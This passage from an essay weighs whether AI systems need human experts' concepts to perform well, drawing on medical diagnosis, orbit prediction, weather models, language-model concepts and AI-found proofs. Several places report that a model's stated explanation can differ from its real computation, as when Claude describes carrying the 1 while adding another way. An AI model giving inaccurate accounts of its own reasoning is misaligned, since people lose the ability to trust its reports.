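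No friend could remember hundreds of Likes and weigh each one correctly, so here the machine gains from cues that people could not use even if they knew about them. But friends are not trained experts, and personality is hard for anyone to judge. The cues may also stop working, because the link between liking a certain band and having a certain personality can change within a few years. The equations contain no explanation of the link that would help anyone foresee the change.

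### Where radiologists look

*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they each examined the same 41 chest X-rays. When they assessed cloudy areas, they looked across both lungs. For a collapsed lung, they concentrated on the top and edges of the chest, where escaped air usually shows. Their gaze paths agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, so a machine should not have to match a radiologist more closely than other radiologists do.

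That study trained a model, GazeX, on the radiologists' gaze. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) did something similar with another model, CoGaze, and found that the model's maps of important regions agreed with where radiologists had looked. Because both models learned from gaze, neither can show whether an accurate model would learn to look in the same places without gaze data.

Even unprompted agreement between a model and experts about where to look would be hard to interpret. Any accurate detector of a collapsed lung has to use the edges of the lung, because the evidence is there. Two observers can also look at the same spot but use different cues, one the outline of the lung and the other a drainage tube. Researchers would have to change the cues separately to find out which one a model uses, as they did with the image of a cat with elephant skin.

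### A system that asks questions and orders tests

The best-known medical result of 2026 comes from a system that works through a case much as a physician does. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The participant, human or machine, decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to give a diagnosis. A language model reveals each piece of information only on request.

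Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses several AI agents to question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right on 80 percent and the physicians on 47 percent.

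The study did not include specialists, who usually handle such hard cases in hospitals, according to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulated cases did not establish whether the system would improve patient outcomes, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. Still, the system far outperformed trained doctors at a central part of their job.

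The similar procedure is weak evidence that the system also represents illness as doctors do. The test allows every participant the same few actions, and Microsoft designed the panel of agents to resemble a consultation among doctors. Similarly, Deep Blue moved one piece at a time, as human players do, because the rules of chess required it.

The procedure also works with many different language models. The 2025 version raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. According to IT之家, improvements in the underlying models contributed much to the results in *Science*. Most of the system's accuracy therefore comes from those models, and the sequence of questions and tests does not show how they produce it. The agents' written debate is not a reliable guide either, because a model's explanation can differ from its actual computation. Claude's explanation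 of one addition included carrying the 1, although it had added the numbers another way.

The tests a system orders are more informative, because they show which cues it requested. Microsoft reports that its system reached correct diagnoses with fewer tests and at a half to a third of the physicians' cost. This fits Sotala's expectation that capable systems will use information economically. Researchers would have to compare the orders case by case to find out whether the system and the physicians requested the same information.

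### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Physics makes it easier to test whether a machine has learned the experts' theory, because the theory is an equation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

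Newton explained such orbits with a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the *state* of the system, and everything that happens next follows from the state.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had organised its knowledge around this state by looking at how it learned something new. They invented a quantity that depends only on the state, trained the network a little further on 100 examples of it, and recorded its predictions for other orbits. They repeated this with 100 sets of examples. A network that represents orbits in Newton's terms should give similar predictions for orbits in similar states, whatever the new quantity is. This network often gave similar predictions for very different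 states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers then trained the network to predict the force itself. Even after it had received 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They next trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true state, they recovered Newton's law every time.

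A similar test with Othello suggests that such networks instead learn just enough about the board to predict legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Ignoring the difference between those boards makes a representation more compact without affecting predictions of legal moves, but the representation can then be inadequate for other tasks. Networks that were better at keeping different boards apart, and at treating equivalent ones alike, also learned new tasks better, such as judging which colour has more discs.

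In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks exact coordinates and added noise during training. They varied how many past positions a network could use, and used linear probes to look for two theories. One was Newton's force, and the other was the ellipse that Johannes Kepler had used to describe orbits decades before Newton explained them.

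| Past positions available | Fit of the probe for force | Fit of the probe for the ellipse | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

A fit of 1 would be perfect. The result for two positions follows almost directly from the mathematics. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

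and acceleration is force divided by mass. A network that knows only the last two positions therefore has to calculate something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions it can fit a curve to all of them, which averages out the noise and gives better predictions.

A system can predict orbits extremely well without Newton's law, and a network pushed towards Newton's law predicts them slightly worse. This refutes the claim that a machine needs the best human theory to make expert predictions. It does not refute the broader claim that expert performance requires human-like representations, because an ellipse is a human concept too. The probes also do not show whether the networks used the ellipse, or whether the network in the original experiment represented one.

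### Disturbing the weather

Weather forecasting is a harder and more practical case. Conventional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve the equations that meteorologists use to describe the atmosphere. AI weather models instead train on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather and learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. By many common measures, they now forecast better than the best physics-based models.

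Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether Pangu-Weather had learned any physics. They started from an average atmosphere, smoother than any real day in the training data, and disturbed it in one place. Nothing in the model's training prevented a local disturbance from immediately affecting the whole globe, and they expected it to.

When Hakim and Masanam lowered the pressure over part of the North Pacific in a machine-learning weather model and set the wind to zero, air began to flow towards the low pressure. Over the next six hours, it turned clockwise until it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, as expected from the Earth's rotation. Near the equator, where the effect of rotation is weaker, the wind turned more slowly. In another experiment, a weak area of low pressure over the Atlantic faded, while a stronger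 one grew into a hurricane. The stronger one also decayed when they removed all water vapour from the air, since hurricanes draw their energy from condensing vapour. Hakim and Masanam judged these responses qualitatively realistic, but they did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model to compare the sizes of the responses.

Later tests gave more mixed results. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four AI models perfect values for one quantity, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. In the real atmosphere, temperature, wind and pressure constrain one another, so correcting one should also improve the others. Some models did well enough to show promise for planning new satellites, but one did poorly and became unstable in one setting. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that some AI models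 had realistic total energy but moved it unrealistically between large and small weather patterns.

The most striking way AI weather models depart from physics is that they lack the butterfly effect, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, so measuring today's weather ever more precisely helps less and less. The researchers also trained a model to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. Its predictions remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the ordinary version.

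Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of the air. They tested this on a simple artificial system with 8 slow quantities and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from the slow quantities, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks that learned from everything behaved much more like the system itself, but their forecasts of the slow quantities were about seven times worse.

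Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The hourly version had something closer to a butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. It also needs 24 times as many steps, which gives ordinary errors more chances to build up, so its lack of skill may not all come from its more realistic physics. But the less faithful model was also the better forecaster in the artificial system.

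### Records, and a relation that changes

A model that has learned patterns without the theory behind them might be expected to fail when the weather goes beyond anything on record. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind compared with a leading physics-based model. But these AI models gave only one forecast for each time and place, and they had been trained to predict the average of all the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, such a model would forecast 39, even though there is a one-in-four chance of breaking a record of 41.

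In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared systems that produce many possible forecasts. They covered all land areas in 2022 and counted a record when the temperature exceeded the highest value for that place, month and time of day between 1979 and 2017. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast from the European physics-based system. For WeatherNext 2, an AI system, the figure was 9 to 17 percent. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based system's figure to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI systems still gave better probabilities.

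Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that AI's advantage over the physics-based system in forecasting heat grew as temperatures rose further above the old record, although its advantage for wind shrank. The heat advantage grew partly because the physics-based system predicted extreme heat records too often, whereas Wessel and colleagues had found that it underestimated the probability of records. The two studies checked forecasts against different reconstructions of the weather, and Van Velthoven and colleagues show that the choice of reconstruction can reverse the ranking of models.

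A temperature that would be a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on global data may already have learned from similar cases. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that AI models apply what they have learned in one region to similar events in another. The models can still predict rare behaviour poorly. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse with the few that turned suddenly.

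AI climate models have a more serious weakness. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, examined models that calculate how the atmosphere responds to observed sea temperatures. One of them, ACE2-ERA5, also receives the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and it reproduced the warming of the land from 1981 to 2014. When the researchers held carbon dioxide constant and let the seas warm as before, the land stopped warming in ACE2-ERA5's simulation. In physics-based models, warmer seas alone still produced 0.60 degrees of land warming, about two thirds of the 0.90 degrees produced when carbon dioxide also rose.

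Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together throughout the training period, so the model could learn little from the data about their separate effects. Another model reproduced a regular cycle of winds high above the equator, but only for the years in its training data. NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with equations for the large-scale motion of the air, produced the land warming most consistent with the physics-based models.

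How much a system needs a theory therefore depends on what is new about the situation. In a record heatwave, familiar quantities reach unusual values but still affect one another in familiar ways, and AI systems without the meteorologist's equations forecast it better than systems that have them. Matching or beating experts under such conditions does not require their theory. A theory such as Newton's still applies when quantities that always changed together stop doing so, or when someone gives the system a new task, but the learned patterns may not.

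This supports a narrower version of the necessity claim, that a system needs the right causal structure to be reliable when the relations between cues change. It need not get that structure from experts, and might instead learn it from training data in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature varied separately. These systems also have some human-like representations. Pangu-Weather, for example, reproduces the balance between wind and pressure that meteorologists describe, though it does not reproduce the butterfly effect.

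## Do language models reason with human concepts, even when they prove new theorems?

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so the human concepts in its network must have come from chess itself. A language model learns from human writing, including textbooks and research papers, and may have a concept simply because people write about it. Finding a human concept in a language model is therefore weaker evidence of convergence.

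Finding a human concept in a language model is much weaker evidence that capable learners converge on it than finding it in a self-taught program, as some invented figures show. Suppose a self-taught program would have the concept with a probability of 90 percent if capable learners tend to converge on it, and 10 percent if they don't. Finding the concept then multiplies the odds of convergence by nine. For a language model, the second figure might be 80 percent, because the model could have learned the concept from text, so finding it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Cases where human writing leaves something out are more informative.

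### Concepts learned from text

The odd-one-out task, which Muttenthaler and colleagues used for vision, also works with words. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which has more in common with milk. The paper's 1,854 objects form about a billion possible triplets, and its 1.45 million judgements cover roughly 0.13 percent of them.

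To predict the rest, researchers describe each object with a short list of scores, none of them negative and most of them zero. A made-up version with two scores could look like this:

| | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores, and a formula from Muttenthaler and colleagues' study turns these similarities into the probability that each object is the odd one out. Among a tomato, milk and a table, only the tomato and milk have a similarity above zero. Their similarity is 2, which makes the table the odd one out with a probability of about 79 percent. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 4.5, and the tomato is the odd one out with a probability of about 90 percent.

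In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues applied this method to 4.7 million judgements from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reports that each group's judgements produced 66 scores per object. Many of the models' scores had an obvious meaning, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". They closely resembled the human scores and also matched activity in brain areas that respond selectively to categories such as faces and places.

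These scores describe the models' answers, and a model that has read a lot about tomatoes could answer as people do without organising its knowledge as they do. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead used the internal representations of LLaMA3-70B, an open language model, to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick. The predictions' accuracy stayed below 67.67 percent, the estimated maximum given how much people disagree with one another, so the match was incomplete.

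People's concepts also stay much the same however psychologists measure them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three measures: lists of an object's features, odd-one-out choices, and ratings of how similar two things are. The table gives the share of the variation in human distances between concepts that the model's distances explained.

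| Task given to the model | Human feature lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Odd-one-out choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Similarity ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

The model's feature lists predicted people's similarity ratings far better than the model's own ratings did. It evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it in every task. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the figures matter less than the warning that a single task can make a model look much more or much less human-like than it is.

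Human writing leaves out much of what people know through their senses. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), and in a version published in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared what people and language models know about words. The models could learn from text alone how emotional a word is or how easily it calls up a mental picture, but they did much worse on features that involve the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues think that partial access to the senses might close the gap, and that models trained on images as well as text might show how much access is needed.

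The gap extends to abstract concepts, which people also understand partly through bodily and emotional experience, according to theories of *grounded cognition*. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 language models by repeating two experiments in which people had listed the properties of concepts. The models consistently grounded abstract concepts very differently from people. Yet two of Google's Gemma 3 models had internal features related to sensation, inner states and social life. As with the similarity ratings, information inside a model did not always shape its answers the way it shapes people's.

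Language models' concepts are closest to people's on what people write down, and less close on what people mostly feel or do. We would expect this pattern if the models inherit their concepts from text. We would have less reason to expect it if the structure of the world alone led every capable learner to the same concepts. But that convergence would also depend on what a learner can observe, so the pattern doesn't rule it out.

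*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, reports another difference, which bears directly on Sotala's argument. It compares how people and language models balance brevity against meaning. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids", which saves memory and keeps what is most likely to matter later. Shani and colleagues found that language models form broad categories much like people's but compress more aggressively and so lose some of the finer distinctions people make. For instance, people consider a robin a much more typical bird than a penguin.

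By these measures, the models are more economical than people and less human-like because of it. Sotala expected economy to make machines resemble experts, and it may still do so when the goal is a single decision. But everyday concepts have to serve many purposes, and a detail that one purpose doesn't need may be essential for another. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction, so a human category that looks inefficient may be efficient for something they didn't measure.

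### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Human writing contains many sums and explanations of how to do them, but no record of what happens in the brain of someone who simply knows the answer, so a model that has to answer immediately must develop its own method.

The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, which add by rotating numbers like the hand of a clock, represent each number as a point on a *helix*, the shape of a coiled spring. The position along the spring tracks the size of the number, and the position around the coil tracks its remainder. The models combine several coils of different lengths. For a coil that repeats every T numbers, the number a has the coordinates

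(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

To add a and b, the model has to turn the points for a and b into the point for a + b. Along the spring, this is ordinary addition. Around the coil, it means adding two angles. If α is the angle for a and β the angle for b, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar formula gives the sine. The coordinates of the two numbers therefore contain everything needed to place their sum.

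On a coil that repeats every ten numbers, each number is 36 degrees further round than the last. In the sum 36 + 59, 36 ends in 6 and sits at 216 degrees, while 59 ends in 9 and sits at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees. The digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 95. This step doesn't require carrying, because the coil starts again after every tenth number.

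The last digit alone doesn't distinguish 95 from 85 or 15, but a rough estimate of the total does. If the estimate is 92 or 98, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by changing the models' internal activity. They found that the helix was strongly involved in addition and subtraction, and also involved in multiplication, division and calculations with remainders.

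When adding numbers, Claude also handles the size of the total and its last digit separately. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the path for the last digit included features that act like entries in a table of single-digit sums. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when Claude was working out the year of a journal volume from its number in a list of references. This piece of arithmetic is a concept and not just a memorised answer, because Claude could reuse it in very different texts.

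Like schoolchildren, Claude memorises single-digit sums, but it uses an estimate instead of carrying. When asked how it adds, it still describes carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

### New theorems from familiar ideas

A previously unproved theorem is a harder test because no text contained its proof. By late 2026, language models had proved many theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The models could still have built those proofs from ideas they had read about.

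The first historically significant AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine, came in May 2026. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* describes how an internal OpenAI model found a better arrangement. The model built a highly symmetrical grid in a higher dimension, where even more pairs of points are the same distance apart, and then flattened it into two dimensions, like a shadow. The flattened arrangement looks nothing like a grid. Mathematicians already knew about such grids and their shadows, but from a part of mathematics far from this problem. Within weeks, they substantially improved on the model's result.

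The discovery resembles AlphaZero's chess concepts, many of which were new combinations of ideas that grandmasters already had. A proof about fluids resembles them too. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this can happen if an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says credit for the key ideas belongs to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba.

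Two months later Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to prove blow-up without the outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) that the proof follows one of the approaches experts had expected. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

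We can trace the ideas more precisely in a case from computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many results in the field rested on the assumption that no method could do much better. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted that assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Claude discovered, which takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even if we ignore any extra work in each step, but the assumption ruled out any exponent below 2.

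Computer scientists already knew how to turn 3SUM into a problem about finding triangles in a network. They had mostly used this link to argue that the triangle problem must be hard, since 3SUM seemed to be. Claude found a faster way to solve the triangle problem, which the same link turned into a faster way to solve 3SUM. According to *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026), the main new component modifies matrix multiplication methods from 1981 and 1982.

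Six weeks after Alman and Vassilevska Williams reported Claude's algorithm, Chan and colleagues published a different one for lists of whole numbers. It uses *inclusion–exclusion*, a way of counting things in overlapping groups by adding the groups and subtracting the overlaps, and does not multiply matrices. The solution takes about five pages. Knowing that a faster algorithm existed must have helped them, but their algorithm shows that Claude's approach was not the only one. So even within human mathematics, a problem can be solved with different sets of concepts.

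### A strange new code

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains something less familiar. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which we colour the points of a network, and each link has a rule that pairs the colours one to one. For example, if one end is red, the other must be blue, and if one end is green, the other must be red. When some colouring obeys every rule, we can find it easily by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if that fails. But according to the conjecture, with enough colours, it is *NP-hard* to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of others for which nobody knows a fast method.

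To prove results like this, researchers often write each point's colour in a *code*, a long string with so much repetition that a test can detect an invalid string by reading only a few places in it. One example is the *long code*, which lists the answers to every yes-or-no question about the colour. With ten colours, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, questions. A *noise test* compares the answers to two slightly different questions, which usually match if the string describes a real colour.

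OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with more than 370 other results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called it "some alien craziness". The code is recursive, meaning that it builds larger versions out of smaller ones, and it is neither the long code nor the better-known alternative, the short code.

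The code is strong evidence that a language model can go beyond the concepts it has read about. It is less clear how far the proof departs from human concepts, because a code with a noise test is a familiar kind of tool in this field. Moshkovitz also suspects that there may be another proof that uses a code she considers natural. If she is right, an expert's concepts would have been enough to prove the theorem, though experts had not found a proof.

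She was also reacting to the writing. The citations were often irrelevant, and the claims about the noise test were scattered through the paper, so she asked OpenAI's model Astra to collect them. Human mathematics might seem alien too if explained that badly. In August Alpöge had used Claude to write a paper of nearly 100 pages about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. One expert called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", Quanta Magazine reports, and Alpöge agreed. Moshkovitz sent her comments on the night of the release, so the code may well seem less strange with a better explanation.

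### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the new proofs, that of the Riemann hypothesis, is also the hardest to read. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by treating each whole number x as prime with a probability of 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. We would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million, and there are actually 78,498. According to the hypothesis, this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a million.

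On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the original to a larger family of problems. He released it only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The files passed all of his checks within a day, including one with a second, independently written checking program.

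The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns the number of solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's idea was to construct a function that is zero at every solution. The function must also be very flat there, so that each zero counts m times, just as x = 0 counts three times as a zero of x³. A function of degree D has at most D zeros counted in this way. If there are N solutions, then

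mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

The larger m is compared with D, the tighter the limit on the number of solutions.

Mathematicians differentiate a function to measure how flat it is, but they have no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. According to Alpöge, the new proof replaces the repeated zero with a chain of *theta lifts*, standard operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition of the zero. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge thinks this step would astonish other mathematicians.

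Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were therefore both known, but using such a long chain of lifts in place of a repeated zero was new. Other mathematicians also recognised much of what the proof uses. Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people could have mastered so much of the field, and Alpöge says that he has not mastered some of it himself.

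The proof uses human concepts impressively, but Claude did not rediscover them independently. It had read the literature, and Alpöge guided the work for months. He chose the analogy with Stepanov's argument and the setting in which to pursue it, and Claude did more and more of the work as they neared the end. Most of OpenAI's results in October came from a single prompt, so they are better evidence of what a model does without a mathematician guiding it.

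At first nobody could follow the proof. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge thought too unreadable to publish. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Michael Rubinstein soon produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It explains how the hypothesis for the original case follows from one central inequality, but it reduces that inequality to 13 further statements and fully proves none of them. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

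The proof's length is a poor guide to how strange its ideas are, because most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version that proves exactly the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. An edition meant for human readers also proves them all, in about 300,000 lines.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil published a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). If the draft had been correct, mathematicians could have checked whether an independent human proof relied on the same ideas as Claude's. But within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

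### What a readable proof can show

Claude can give a correct, readable proof that 36 + 59 ends in 5 ("Six and nine make fifteen, so write 5 and carry the 1"), but it finds that digit in another way. A readable proof of a new theorem might be just as poor a guide to how a model found the proof, because people can check any valid proof one step at a time, whatever process led to it. Similarly, Press and Golubev described Stockfish's choices in terms of familiar chess motifs without showing that the engine uses them.

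A written proof may not describe the proof that the computer checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines the Lean proof that accompanied OpenAI's September result and finds that it does not correspond to the written proof. Lean verifies only the argument in the code, so someone who studied the written version to learn which ideas established the theorem could be studying the wrong ideas.

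Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, but a model usually works on a hard theorem by producing a long text, in which each step becomes part of the input for later steps. If it writes that a problem reduces to one about triangles, that concept can affect the result, whereas an explanation produced after the answer cannot. This is a good reason to expect human concepts to play a real part in the models' mathematics, at least between one written step and the next. It applies more to the working notes than to the finished paper, which may leave out the dead ends and present the ideas in a different order.

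In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that an unreadable proof lacks something essential. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then share those ideas. They want this kind of intelligibility to be part of what counts as a proof. If we accepted their definition, a machine could not prove anything without ideas that people can understand, and the necessity claim would be partly true by definition. But we would learn little from this about what machines need to find out which mathematical statements are true, since a computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands.

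In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, argues that mathematicians can no longer treat a new proof as a sign that someone has understood something. He proposes that they give a "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given a new proof. Tao also wants more credit for what he calls digestion, which includes finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett).

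Digesting a model's work complicates the evidence about machines, because it replaces the model's ideas with ones that suit people. Chan and colleagues' five pages are easier to follow than Claude's algorithm partly because they use a different method. In a few years, textbooks may contain a short, natural proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it won't show readers how Claude represented the problem in November 2026.

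Researchers could learn more from interventions like those that revealed how models add. They could alter a model's internal representation of a theta lift partway through a proof and see which later steps change. If the changes followed the rules that number theorists use for theta lifts, the model would be reasoning with their concept, not just using their word for it.

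## What would follow for how capable a superintelligent system could become, and how fast?

Sotala asked how much better than people an AI could become, and how easily. He considers a system intelligent if it learns, from little data, to predict which of its actions will further its goals. By that measure, a system could be superintelligent without thinking in ways nobody can imagine, because it might have much the same representations as a human expert and do more with them.

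### Doing more with the same representations

Sotala divides expertise into a large stock of accurate mental representations and the ability to combine them in a mental simulation of how events might unfold. According to Klein, people's simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next, perhaps because working memory cannot hold more. In one of Klein's examples, a professor used only the rates of inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict, fairly accurately, how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a free market. Less skilled experts named two factors, ran no simulation and relied mostly on their political leanings. The professor wrongly expected the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised. Adding the government's greater caution as a fourth factor might have made the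 simulation considerably better.

Computer models can have thousands of variables, so Sotala infers that an AI with expert-like representations could run simulations too large for any person and correct the assumptions that failed, because every assumption would be written out. He admits that combining models from different fields would take far more memory and computing power than computer models used at the time.

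An AI could also attend to several things at once. Sotala gives the example of Bill Flack, a very successful amateur forecaster, who had to judge whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack first checked whether polonium could still be detectable after several years, then considered how it could have got there. Israel or a Palestinian enemy might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. A person has to research these possibilities one at a time while keeping the main question in mind, whereas an AI could give each one to a separate process and pool the results. Microsoft's diagnostic system already divides its work among several agents.

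More memory might help less than it seems. Sotala points out that human working memory is not like a computer's memory chips. People may differ in working memory partly because some are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. If so, a machine would need better methods as well as more hardware, and choosing the right cues would still matter.

Goldberg's equations outperformed the clinicians they modelled just by being consistent, which is a small demonstration of the sufficiency claim. But the improvement was not large, and Sotala needs evidence that performance can far exceed the ordinary human level.

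### How good were the superforecasters?

Sotala found this evidence in a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2013. Participants estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the methods of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, whom it called *superforecasters*, in five teams of 12.

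The tournament used the *Brier score*, which for a single forecast is

B = Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

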